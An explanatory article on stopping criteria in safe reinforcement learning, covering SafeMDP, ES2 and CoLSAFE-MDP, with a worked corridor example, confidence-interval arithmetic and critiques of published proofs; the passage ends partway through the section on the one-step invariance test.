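# When to stop exploring: stopping criteria in safe reinforcement learning

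## How an agent learns which states are safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. It looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, that maximizes the total reward. Most learning algorithms find good policies by trial and error, which does no harm in a board game. A rover on the rim of a crater cannot learn that way, because one bad fall ends the mission. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a similar case in medicine, choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen pattern causes pain.

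Research on safe exploration deals with agents that must learn without entering an unsafe state. In a common method, the agent begins in a few states that it knows are safe, takes measurements there, and uses them to certify some neighbouring states as safe. It then moves into those states and measures again, so the certified set grows outwards. Enlarging the set takes time away from earning reward, since moves made to take measurements often earn little, and past a certain point a larger set may not improve the policy. A stopping criterion determines when the agent stops enlarging the set and concentrates on reward.

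### The problem and its two assumptions

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stated the task as a constrained Markov decision process: a model of states, actions and rewards in which a policy must also satisfy a constraint. There are finitely many states. The moves are deterministic and the agent knows them in advance, so it can tell exactly where action a taken in state s will lead. It does not know the reward r(s) of a state, nor the value of the safety function g(s), a number attached to each state. A state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent receives noisy measurements of both functions as it moves about, and its task is to

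maximise V(s_t) = E[ r(s_t) + γ·r(s_{t+1}) + γ²·r(s_{t+2}) + … ]

subject to g(s) ≥ h at every step, now and later.

V is the value function, the discounted sum of future rewards that a policy earns from a given state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones. The constraint applies at every step, including while the agent is still learning. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that many constrained reinforcement learning methods guarantee safety only once the policy has converged, or only on average, and that neither guarantee helps if a single violation wrecks the machine.

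*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes it workable to assume that the agent knows all the moves in advance, by putting what it doesn't know about the terrain into the safety function. The paper's simulated Mars rover plans its moves as if the planet were flat and it could drive to any neighbouring square. The safety function then depends on the height difference between squares. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the same kind of construction to moves with random outcomes.

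The agent also needs a seed set, a group of states that it knows to be safe before learning starts, because otherwise it can't know whether its first move is safe. Turchetta and his co-authors further require that the agent can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set. A single state with a "stay" action meets that requirement.

The safety function must also have some regularity, meaning that nearby states have similar values. If g could jump arbitrarily between neighboring states, measuring it at one would give no information about the others, and the agent could learn whether a state is safe only by entering it. Sui and his co-authors call the task hopeless without assumptions of this kind.

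As an example, consider an agent in a corridor of six cells, spaced one unit apart, where it can move left, move right or stay. The threshold is h = 0 and the seed set contains only cell 1. The true safety values, which the agent does not know, are g = 2.0, 1.8, 1.4, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, so the first five cells are safe and the sixth is not.

### Confidence intervals

The agent observes g(s) only with noise, so for each state it keeps a confidence interval, from l(s) to u(s), that contains g(s) with high probability. The width of the interval, w(s) = u(s) − l(s), measures how much the agent still has to learn about s. Under the earliest stopping criterion in this line of work, the agent stops exploring once the relevant widths are small.

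Wachi and Sui compute the intervals with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any measurement, many smooth curves are plausible candidates for g. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it less plausible. How far the effect of a measurement spreads depends on the kernel, a function k(s, s′) that fixes how closely the values at two states go together. From the measurements so far, the process yields a best guess μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, visited or not, and the interval is

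μ(s) ± √β · σ(s).

σ is small near measured states and large far from them. A larger factor β makes the agent more cautious by widening the intervals. Wider intervals miss the true value less often, but they also let the agent certify fewer states as safe.

For the intervals to hold simultaneously at all times with probability at least 1 − Δ, where Δ is the failure probability the designer accepts, β must grow with the noise, the required confidence and the amount of information the measurements could have supplied. β also depends on B, an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's function space. Loosely speaking, B limits how rough g can be. The designer has to supply B in advance, and Fiedler and his co-authors, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), knew of no way to derive it from realistic assumptions in non-trivial cases.

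Murali and colleagues estimate g(s) without a Gaussian process, using a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of s (the Nadaraya–Watson estimator). Their interval extends on either side of the estimate by L·λ plus a noise term, where L limits how fast g can change from state to state. The noise term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nearby measurements. The L·λ term stays, because more data do not remove the error from averaging over neighbours with different true values. In exchange, the update takes constant time per measurement, whereas the time for Gaussian-process inference grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

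The choice of λ matters a good deal. In their experiments L is 0.08 and λ is 1, so the permanent part of the error is only 0.08. In the corridor, where L is 1, the same λ would leave a margin of error of more than 1.0 on either side of every estimate. The agent usually could not certify even cell 2, as the arithmetic below shows.

Whichever method produces the intervals, the agent keeps the intersection of all intervals so far, not just the latest one. If the first measurements of cell 1 give the interval from 1.3 to 2.3 and later ones give 1.7 to 2.5, the agent keeps 1.7 to 2.3. The intersection contains the true value if every interval does. The lower bound l(s) also never decreases, and the upper bound u(s) never increases. Without this step, a run of unlucky readings might lower l(s) and cancel a certificate the agent already relies on. For seed states, the intersection starts from the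 range [h, ∞) because they are known in advance to be safe.

### From a measured cell to its neighbours

The step from "this state is safe" to "the next one is safe too" rests on the Lipschitz constant L. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them:

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′).

If the agent knows that g(s′) is at least l(s′), then g(s) is at least l(s′) − L·d(s, s′). When that lower bound is at least h, the agent can certify s as safe without visiting it.

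In the corridor, the assumption holds with L = 1, since the largest step between neighbours, from 0.4 to −0.5, is 0.9. Before any measurement, the agent knows only that g(1) is at least 0, so its lower bound for cell 2 is 0 − 1 = −1, which is below the threshold. It has to stay in cell 1 and measure. Once it has narrowed the interval for cell 1 to between 1.7 and 2.3, the lower bound for cell 2 rises to 1.7 − 1 = 0.7, and the agent certifies cell 2. Cell 3 is two units away, so its lower bound is 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 and it remains uncertified, although its true value of 1.4 is far above the threshold. Cell 1 alone could certify cell 3 only if l(1) reached 2.0, the true value of g(1), and noisy measurements do not raise it that far.

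So the agent moves to cell 2 and measures there. If it finds l(2) = 1.5, it certifies cell 3, because 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The table gives the margin at each step, which is how far the lower bound of the left-hand neighbour can be below that neighbour's true value and still certify the cell.

| Cell | True g | Margin for certifying it from the cell on its left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | seed cell |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 − 1 = 1.0 |
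| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |

The margins shrink as the agent approaches the unsafe cell, so each further cell requires more precise measurements. A rough estimate of g(1) is enough to open cell 2, but the agent must know g(4) to within 0.2 before it can open cell 5. It therefore takes a large share of its measurements at the edge of the safe region.

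The safety argument for this procedure is short, and Murali and his co-authors write it out as an induction. The seed states are safe by assumption. Suppose that every state certified so far is safe and that all the intervals are correct. A newly certified state s has some certified state s′ near it with

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h,

so s is safe as well. An agent that only ever enters certified states thus stays safe with at least the probability that the intervals hold. The argument also needs a value of L that is large enough, and Tokmak and co-authors, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), consider estimating L about as difficult as estimating the norm bound behind the Gaussian-process intervals.

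A Gaussian process gives the agent a second way to certify a state, because it also provides intervals for unvisited states. The agent can accept a state s directly when that state's own lower bound l(s) is at least h. Turchetta and his co-authors did this in their rover experiments. The corridor example uses only the Lipschitz rule, so readers can check every step by hand.

### Getting there and getting back

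Even if a state satisfies the constraint, an agent may be unable to reach it or leave it without passing through unsafe states. An agent that moves from state to state has to plan for both difficulties. Neither arises in the bandit problems that Sui and colleagues studied, because a physician can choose any certified therapy next, regardless of the previous one.

The requirement that the agent can always return comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most exploration algorithms assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Physical systems are rarely ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter can't take off again, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift can't ski back out. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore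 restricted the agent to policies under which, if someone recalled it at a random moment, it could get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability.

In a test of this idea, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 time steps to reduce the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map. Without any safety constraint, it reduced the entropy by only 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater. The reduction was 7,680 with a required return probability of 0.98, and 35,975 with 0.70. A return guarantee can therefore increase exploration, though a very strict one increases it much less.

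The problem is hard in their setting because the agent is uncertain about where its moves lead. Deciding whether a policy with the required guarantee exists is NP-hard in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They also argued against defining safety through sets of safe states, since the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. That objection doesn't apply when moves are known and deterministic. Whether a path leads back from s then depends only on s and the set of states the agent may travel through, and an ordinary graph search can determine whether one exists.

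In their exploration algorithm, SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues expressed this requirement as two operations on sets of states. Reachability adds to a set X every state the agent can reach from X in one action. Returnability finds the states from which the agent can get back to X, by a path of any length, without leaving a second set of states that all satisfy the safety constraint.

In the corridor both conditions are easy to meet, because the agent can always turn round. If there were a ledge between cells 3 and 4, the agent could drop from 3 to 4 but could not climb back. It could stay in cell 4 forever without harm, but the cell would fail the return test. The agent must therefore not enter it, because it could never go back to cells 1 to 3 to take a measurement or collect a reward.

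Their rover experiment compared the full algorithm with versions that each lacked one component. It used a smaller patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. A rover that respected the safety threshold but ignored whether it could return safely soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A rover that planned for its return but ignored the safety threshold drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. The full algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations without attempting any unsafe actions.

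### The pessimistic and the optimistic safe set

The pessimistic safe set contains the states that the agent may enter. It starts as the seed set. At each update, the agent first collects every state s for which some member s′ of the previous pessimistic set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. The new pessimistic set consists of the states in this collection that are at most one move from the previous set and have a path back to it inside the collection.

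With l(1) = 1.7, the corridor's pessimistic set grows from {1} to {1, 2}. The one-move condition limits it to one new cell per update, however good the measurements are. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, removed this delay by repeating the expansion until no more states enter. Their version reaches the same final set as the older rule, but in a chain of m states where each state's lower bound is already high enough to certify the next, it needs one iteration instead of m − 1.

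The optimistic safe set is built the same way, with u in place of l. It starts as the seed set and adds every state s for which some member s′ satisfies u(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, again subject to reachability and returnability. It contains the states that could still prove safe if g took its highest plausible values. Several stopping criteria depend on this set because it shows what further exploration might gain, but the agent does not use it to decide where it may go.

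The upper bound is high for a cell that the agent has not measured. In Murali et al.'s version, it is infinite if there are no measurements within distance λ of the cell. The optimistic set can therefore expand beyond the pessimistic one. While the agent is still measuring cell 1, the optimistic set adds cell 2, because u(1) − 1 = 1.3. It then adds cell 3, because cell 2's upper bound is infinite, and continues in this way until it covers all six cells, including the unsafe one.

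A state may lie outside the optimistic set merely because no plausible measurement would let the agent certify it as safe, so Wachi and Sui slightly overstate the case when they describe the states outside this set as unsafe with high probability. Suppose cell 4 had the value 0.9 instead of 1.2. Cell 5, at 0.4, would still be safe, but the Lipschitz rule could never certify it from the left, because even perfect knowledge of cell 4 would guarantee only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for cell 5. Turchetta et al. (2019) more exactly treat the two sets as inner and outer approximations of the states that the agent can safely reach from the seed.

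The two sets also differ in how they drop a state. Wachi and Sui build each optimistic set on the previous one, so cell 6, once inside, stays at least until its upper bound falls below 0. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* rebuilds the optimistic set from the current pessimistic set at every iteration. There, with the same Lipschitz test, cell 6 drops out once the agent has certified cells 1 to 5 and pushed u(5) below 1.0 and u(4) below 2.0, because no certified cell could then prove it safe. The difference matters for any stopping rule that continues exploration until no attractive state remains outside the pessimistic set.

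### Three promises

An algorithm of this kind can come with three different promises, and a stopping criterion affects them in different ways.

Wachi and Sui prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every state the agent enters is safe, meaning that g(s) ≥ h. This holds both during exploration and later, when the agent pursues reward. The guarantee depends on the pessimistic set being correct, whatever its size.

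**Complete exploration** means that the agent eventually certifies every state it can safely reach. Since measurements are noisy, the definition needs a tolerance ε. It uses a hypothetical agent that has an estimate of g accurate to within ε on its current set, adds every state that it can then certify, enter and leave again, and repeats this until nothing changes. Exploration is complete if the pessimistic set contains at least the states that this hypothetical agent finds, and no states beyond those that an agent with perfect measurements would find. In the corridor, the hypothetical agent finds cells 1 to 5 if ε is at most 0.2, cells 1 to 4 if ε = 0.3, and cells 1 to 3 if ε = 0.5. It cannot reach cell 6 at any tolerance.

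The agent's policy earns **near-optimal reward**, meaning that its value from the current state is at least the best achievable value minus a stated margin. Wachi and Sui define "best achievable" over the states that an agent can safely learn about at tolerance ε, which excludes any reward in cell 6 or in a safe cell that the agent cannot certify as safe.

An agent that stays in cell 1 never makes an unsafe visit, but it explores nothing and may collect almost no reward. SafeMDP explores completely, regardless of reward. An agent that stops early deliberately gives up complete exploration to try to preserve its reward. Stopping with only cells 1 and 2 certified loses no reward if cell 2 has the highest reward, but could lose most of the available reward if the highest is in cell 5.

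## Stopping when the remaining uncertainty is small

Even an agent that ignores reward while exploring needs a test for when to stop, because noisy measurements never determine a safety value exactly. The oldest test comes from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues devised for bandit problems. Turchetta and colleagues adapted it in SafeMDP for agents that have to travel between states. In both algorithms, the agent keeps measuring until the confidence intervals at points that could expand the known safe set are no wider than the designer's preset tolerance ε.

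### Expanders

Many intervals in the certified set have no bearing on expansion. A state deep inside the set may be too far from any uncertified state to help certify one, however high its safety value turns out to be. The agent therefore measures only expanders. For a certified state s, let e(s) be the number of uncertified states s′ with

u(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The state s is an expander if e(s) > 0, which means the agent could certify at least one more state from s if the true value there were as high as the upper bound allows.

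Suppose the agent in the corridor has certified cells 1 and 2 and knows that g(2) is at most 2.2. Cell 2 is an expander because a value of 2.2 would certify cell 3 (2.2 − 1 = 1.2) and cell 4 (2.2 − 2 = 0.2). A state can stop being an expander in two ways. The agent may certify all the states that it could have helped certify, or the state's upper bound may fall too low to certify any new ones. Cell 5 stops being an expander in the second way, because its true value is 0.4 and it can no longer certify cell 6 once its upper bound u(5) is below 1.0.

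Restricting measurements to expanders saves a lot of time. In their Mars simulation, Turchetta et al. also ran a version in which the rover went to the most uncertain safe transition, whether or not it could expand the safe set. That rover stayed safe but covered far less of the safely reachable area than the full algorithm in the same number of iterations.

The Lipschitz constant L plays a different role here than it did for the rover, which certified states directly from their Gaussian-process intervals and used L only to find expanders. If L is too large, the rover runs out of expanders early and stops too soon, and if L is too small, it takes pointless measurements. Neither error lets the rover enter an unsafe state.

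SafeOpt has a second group of choices to measure, the maximizers. These are certified choices that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound found so far. SafeOpt uses a single function as both reward and safety value, and the agent always tries the most uncertain choice across the two groups. SafeMDP has no reward to maximise, so it drops the maximizers. The stopping test that later work adopted from SafeMDP therefore depends only on safety.

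### The algorithm line by line

SafeMDP begins with the seed set as its pessimistic safe set. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Update the confidence interval of every state.
2. Collect every state that the Lipschitz rule certifies from a member of the previous pessimistic set.
3. Keep the collected states that also meet the one-move and return conditions. They form the new pessimistic set.
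4. Find the expanders in the new set.
5. If there are none, or if the widest interval among them is at most ε, stop.
6. Otherwise choose the expander with the widest interval.
7. Travel to it by the shortest path through certified states, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds.
8. Measure the safety function there, update the Gaussian process and return to step 1.

The published listing has the stopping test at the end of the loop, but a program must check whether the set of expanders is empty before choosing an expander from it.

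Choosing the widest interval gets the most information out of each measurement, but the next target may be at the other end of the map. Turchetta and co-authors acknowledge that this can lead to long paths. Wachi and Sui, who use the same expanders and targets, suggest favouring paths through uncertain states so that the agent learns more on the way, but in their experiments they minimised path length.

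### What the final set contains

The completeness theorem compares the pessimistic set with the two sets that the hypothetical agent of the previous section would find. Write R_ε for the set it finds when it knows g to within ε, and R_0 for the set it finds with perfect measurements. With probability at least 1 − Δ, there is a time t₀, no later than a bound t* that the next part explains, at which

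R_ε ⊆ pessimistic safe set ⊆ R_0.

The second inclusion means the agent certifies nothing outside the truly safe, reachable region. It holds because every certificate uses a lower bound l(s′) that is at most g(s′), so an agent with perfect measurements could issue the same certificate.

The first inclusion explains why a small width among the expanders is enough. Suppose that the agent has stopped and some state of R_ε is still missing. Then the hypothetical agent could certify a missing state s from some state s′ that the real agent already has, which means that

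g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Since u(s′) is at least g(s′), the state s′ passes the expander test. The agent stopped, so the interval of s′ is at most ε wide, and l(s′) is at least g(s′) − ε. Therefore l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, and the agent would already have certified s. The same argument applies to each state on the path back from s, so it also covers returnability.

The argument depends on the unstated condition that the pessimistic set already contains every state the current bounds certify, and the one-move condition in step 3 can delay this. For example, in a corridor of three cells, suppose a good measurement of cell 1 certifies cells 2 and 3 together. Step 3 adds cell 2 but not yet cell 3. Every state now has a certificate, so step 4 finds no expanders, and an agent that follows the listing literally stops without adding cell 3. The theorem still holds because its proof is about the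 set's growth until it stops growing and doesn't use the stopping test. The repeated expansion from the 2019 version of the method avoids the problem if the agent completes it before looking for expanders.

### How long the agent needs

The time bound comes from counting how often the set can grow. While the set stays the same, the algorithm always measures the expander with the widest confidence interval, and after T such measurements that interval is no wider than a constant times √(β·Γ/T). β is the factor that scales the confidence intervals, and Γ is the most information about g that the measurements could have provided. After a number of measurements proportional to β·Γ/ε², every expander's interval is therefore narrow enough, and by the argument above the set must then grow unless it already contains R_ε. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses the same two cases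 for an extension of SafeOpt to several constraints. Each time the set grows it gains at least one state, and it always stays within R_0, so the number of states in R_0 limits the number of rounds.

Turchetta and co-authors count measurements. In Theorem 1 of their paper, Wachi and Sui count moves, so they multiply by the diameter D, the number of moves the agent may need between the two states that are farthest apart. Their t* is the smallest whole number with

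t* / (β·Γ) ≥ C · |R_0| · D / ε², where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σ_noise²).

β and Γ are evaluated at time t*, and σ_noise is the size of the measurement noise. With finitely many states, t* is approximately proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε makes t* about four times as long. The proportionality would be exact if β and Γ were constant. The approximation is good because Γ grows only logarithmically with time and β grows even more slowly.

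The square arises for the same reason as it does with ordinary averages. The uncertainty of an average of n noisy readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many readings.

The constants in such bounds are very pessimistic. The SafeMDP proof sets β to 2B + 300·Γ·log³(t/Δ). At t = 100 and Δ = 0.05, the factor 300·log³(t/Δ) alone is about 130,000, so the intervals extend more than 360·√Γ standard deviations on either side of the estimate. In the rover simulation, Turchetta and co-authors fixed β at 2, which gives intervals of 1.4 standard deviations on either side. They also ended each run after 525 iterations or at the first unsafe action, so the simulation did not measure how long the agent takes to satisfy the ε rule.

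### The corridor at different tolerances

Suppose, for example, that the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent uses intervals that extend two standard errors on either side of the average. After n readings in a cell, the interval extends 1/√n on either side, so it is 2/√n wide. Assume also that every estimate equals the true value and that readings in one cell give information about other cells only through the Lipschitz rule.

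With ε = 0.1, the agent first measures cell 1 and gets an interval of 1.0 to 3.0, which is just enough to certify cell 2. It certifies cell 3 after two readings in cell 2, and cell 4 after seven readings in cell 3. To certify cell 5, l(4) must reach 1.0, so the agent takes 25 readings in cell 4 to narrow its interval to the required maximum width of 0.4. It needs only three readings in cell 5, because u(5) then falls to 0.98 and cell 5 is no longer an expander. The upper bounds of cells 1 to 4 are too low to certify cell 6 from farther away, so no expander remains. The agent stops with cells 1 to 5, the largest set it could safely certify.

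With ε = 0.5, the run is the same until the agent has taken 16 readings in cell 4. The interval there then extends from 0.95 to 1.45, so its width of 0.5 meets the tolerance. Cell 4 is still an expander, since 1.45 − 1 = 0.45, but it is the only one, so the agent stops with cells 1 to 4 certified. Cell 5 is also safe, and nine more readings would have certified it.

| ε | Cells guaranteed | Cells certified in this run | Readings | Why the agent stops |
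|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 43 or 44 | no expander left |
| 0.3 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 43 or 44 | no expander left |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 31 or 32 | cell 4 is narrow enough |

(The totals include some extra readings in cells 1 and 2, which remain expanders for a while because their upper bounds are high. They vary by one, depending on which cell the agent picks when two are equally wide.)

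At ε = 0.5 the theorem guaranteed only cells 1 to 3. The agent did better because its estimates equalled the true values, so each lower bound was only 0.25, half the interval's width, below the true value. But the true value can also lie at the upper end of the interval. If the interval for cell 3 ran from 0.9 to 1.4, the highest lower bound the agent could compute for cell 4 would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and it would stop with three cells. A cell is certain to enter the set only if the margin for certifying it, as listed in the previous section, is at least ε, though ε/2 is enough when the estimates are exact.

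The first two rows describe the same run. In this corridor the tolerance has no effect until it reaches 0.4, because below that the agent runs out of expanders first. The theoretical bound still grows as the tolerance shrinks. With five safe cells and a diameter of 5, the right-hand side of the formula is about 500 at ε = 0.5 and 12,400 at ε = 0.1, and t* is larger by a further factor of β·Γ. The agent took 43 or 44 readings, plus a few moves between cells.

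The tolerance is needed when a true value lies exactly on the boundary. If g(4) were 1.0 instead of 1.2, l(4) would always be below 1.0 and u(4) above it. Cell 4 would stay an expander forever, so without a tolerance the agent would never stop. With ε = 0.1 it would stop after 400 readings in cell 4, and with ε = 0.05 after 1,600. In this case the run time does grow with the inverse square of ε, and the agent gains no new cell.

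### Requiring a small width everywhere: CoLSAFE-MDP

Murali and colleagues apply the test to every certified state instead of only the expanders. In their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, an expander is a certified state from which one move leads to a state that belongs to the optimistic safe set but not to the pessimistic one. The agent goes to the widest expander or, if there is none, to the widest certified state. Exploration ends when

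w(s) ≤ 2β̄ for every state s in the pessimistic safe set,

where the designer chooses β̄. (The paper's text gives the limit as β̄, but its algorithm and proofs use 2β̄.) After that the agent looks for the best policy inside the certified set.

The wider test has a purpose that the ε rule lacks. The agent measures the reward and the safety function together at each state it visits, so both estimates are averages of readings from the same states. Murali and co-authors also assume that both functions have the same Lipschitz constant and noise level. The same error bound, b(s) = L·λ + the noise term, therefore applies to both estimates.

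When the agent knows the safety of every certified state to within β̄, it also knows each state's reward to within β̄. Testing only the expanders would not ensure this, since an interior state may have a high reward and a wide interval.

The reward guarantee follows in two steps. In the second phase the agent plans with the upper bound on each reward, which exceeds the true reward by at most 2β̄. Over an infinite future the discounted overestimates add up to at most 2β̄·(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the agent's policy earns at least the best value available in the safe space minus

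2β̄ / (1 − γ).

The designer cannot make this margin arbitrarily small, because exploration ends only if β̄ is greater than the permanent error L·λ. In the paper's experiments L·λ is 0.08 and γ is 0.99, so the margin must exceed 2 × 0.08 / 0.01 = 16. If rewards ranged from 0 to 1, no policy could earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee would allow a loss of at least 16% of that maximum. A smaller bandwidth λ would lower this minimum, but each reading would then count towards fewer states.

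For the duration of exploration, the paper gives the bound

D·|S|·N,

where |S| is the number of states, N is the number of nearby readings that brings b(s) down to β̄, and D is the longest of the shortest paths between certified states. The reasoning is that the agent can target each state at most N times and needs at most D moves to reach it. N grows roughly as the inverse square of β̄ − L·λ, so the cost rises steeply as the margin approaches its floor. With the paper's settings for its 20 × 20 grid (noise level 0.04 and failure probability 0.05), β̄ = 0.1 gives a margin of 20 and requires N = 97. Reducing the margin to 18 requires about 400. Even in the cheaper case, with D = 38 for a walk between opposite corners, the bound is almost 1.5 million moves. Murali and co-authors point out that exploration should be faster in practice, because each reading also narrows the intervals of neighbouring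 states.

Two steps in these proofs need repair. The first is in the proof of the time bound, which assumes that, as long as exploration continues, the agent's next target has an interval wider than 2β̄. But the agent prefers expanders, and the wide interval may belong to a state that isn't one. In the corridor, for example, take λ = 0.1 and β̄ = 0.25, so that the test requires every certified cell to have an interval no wider than 0.5. Cell 1 stops being an expander once the agent has certified cell 2, when cell 1's interval may still be 2.0 wide. The agent eventually reaches cell 5. Cell 6 never leaves the optimistic set, because the agent has no readings near it and its upper bound stays infinite. Cell 5 therefore remains an expander forever, and the agent keeps measuring it while cell 1's interval stays wide and the test keeps failing. On a two-dimensional map, the agent crosses old states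 on its way to new targets and measures them again, which is probably why exploration did end in the paper's experiments. The proof can be repaired by having the agent target the certified state with the widest interval once all the expanders' intervals are narrow enough.

The second problem affects the reward margin. The proof requires b(s) to be at most β̄, but the agent tests the width of the intersection of all intervals so far, which can be small while b(s) is large. In the earlier example, the intervals from 1.3 to 2.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 have an intersection only 0.6 wide. That passes the test for β̄ = 0.3, but the latest interval has b(s) = 0.4, so the reward estimate could be off by 0.4, more than the theorem allows. Testing b(s) directly would solve this, and the algorithm already computes it.

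### Learning the dynamics instead of a reward

A threshold on uncertainty fits best when accurate knowledge is itself the goal. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies systems that move in continuous time under random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind. The agent has to learn from trial runs how the system responds to its controls. It cannot rule out accidents, so a control counts as safe up to time T if, at every moment until then, the probability that the system is inside the safe region is at least a required level.

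The other conditions have counterparts in SafeMDP. Instead of a seed set, the agent starts with at least one control that it knows to be safe. Instead of a return path, it needs a run to end, again with high probability, in a region from which someone can reset the system to its starting conditions. Most drones are easy to reset during training, but operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

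After each set of runs, the agent updates its estimates of the safety and reset probabilities for every control and time, together with a predictive deviation σ that measures how uncertain they are. A combination of control, time and duration is feasible if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities meet their required levels. The agent next tries the feasible combination with the largest σ, and it stops when

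the largest σ over the feasible set is less than η.

Brogat-Motte and co-authors do not use expanders. Like the designers of CoLSAFE-MDP, they want a model that is accurate over the whole certified region, because it has to predict how the system will behave under controls that the agent has never tried. The threshold η applies to the deviation, not to the width of a confidence interval. The possible error in a safety probability is η multiplied by a confidence factor, which depends on how smooth the designer assumes the safety probabilities to be.

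### Precision where the agent never goes

The ε rule is poorly suited to an agent whose purpose is to collect reward, because its test does not take reward into account. The agent may spend most of its time making precise measurements at the edge of regions that its final policy never visits. Wachi and Sui object that the rule often takes a great many iterations and reduces the reward the agent earns. In their Mars simulation, an agent that explored under the ε rule earned 49% as much reward as an agent with full knowledge of both functions, compared with 78% when it could also stop based on its candidate policy.

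The rule does help when the task may change. A complete certified set remains valid for any reward function, so an operator can give the rover new sampling sites without repeating the exploration. With a single fixed task, the agent takes extra readings for flexibility it does not use. Suppose cell 2 has the highest reward in the corridor. The agent certifies it after the first reading, but under the ε rule with ε = 0.1 it then takes 28 readings in cells 4 and 5, where it has no reason to return. To stop sooner, it would need an upper limit on the rewards in the cells it has not yet certified.

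## Stopping when the best candidate policy stays inside the safe set

The agent can get such a limit by fitting a second Gaussian process to its reward measurements, which gives a confidence interval for the reward in every cell. Wachi and Sui's stopping criterion, Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety (ES2), uses these intervals. It is part of their algorithm SNO-MDP, which enlarges the certified set in the same way as SafeMDP and then searches for the best policy inside it.

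After each trip to an expander, the agent works out which policy would be best if every uncertified cell gave the highest reward it plausibly could. If this candidate policy never leaves the certified set, the agent stops exploring. The ε rule still applies, and exploration ends when either test passes, so adding ES2 cannot prolong exploration. ES2 takes more computing time because the agent has to solve a planning problem at every iteration.

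### The auxiliary problem

The planning problem is a second Markov decision process with the same actions, moves and discount factor as the real one. Its states are those of the optimistic safe set, so the candidate policy may enter cells that the agent itself may not. In place of the unknown true rewards, it uses

r′(s) = μ_r(s) − √α · σ_r(s) if s is certified,

r′(s) = μ_r(s) + √α · σ_r(s) if s is in the optimistic set but not certified.

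Here μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation from the reward's Gaussian process, and α sets the width of the reward intervals, as β does for the safety intervals. Certified states are therefore assigned their lowest plausible reward, and uncertified states their highest.

The agent then solves the equation

V(s) = max over s′ of [ r′(s′) + γ · V(s′) ],

where s′ ranges over the states in the optimistic set that one action reaches from s. The standard method is value iteration. It starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, takes the results as the new V and repeats until the values settle. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ. The candidate policy picks, in each state, the s′ that gives the maximum. The agent only computes this policy and never follows it into an uncertified cell.

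These rewards take their lowest plausible values in the certified set and their highest plausible values elsewhere. If the best policy under them still stays inside the set, Wachi and Sui conclude that the agent does not need a larger one. This doesn't quite follow, because a route that leads outside may also pass through certified cells and lose value when their rewards are lowered. If the agent can't stay in place, a loop between a certified and an uncertified cell could be the best policy and still score poorly under these rewards. In the corridor and in Wachi and Sui's simulations, the agent can stay in any cell, so no loop earns more than staying in the loop's best cell.

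How soon the agent can stop depends on how high the reward bounds are in places it has not seen. One of the simulations used a 20 × 20 grid, a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and α = 3, so a cell far from every reading had an upper bound of √3, or about 1.73. The kernel's length scale was 2, so a reading gave almost no information about a cell six squares away. If such a cell is in the optimistic set and not too distant, the candidate policy will head for it unless some certified cell has a lower bound near 1.73. ES2 therefore shortens exploration most when the agent finds a high reward early. A designer who knows the highest possible reward could help by capping the upper bounds at that value. Wachi and Sui assume that a maximum exists, but r′ does not use it.

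### A one-step test of invariance

Let π be the candidate policy, and let f(s, a) be the state to which action a leads from s. The set Y contains the next states that π picks from all the certified states:

Y = { f(s, π(s)) : s in the pessimistic safe set }.

The agent stops exploring if

Y ⊆ pessimistic safe set.

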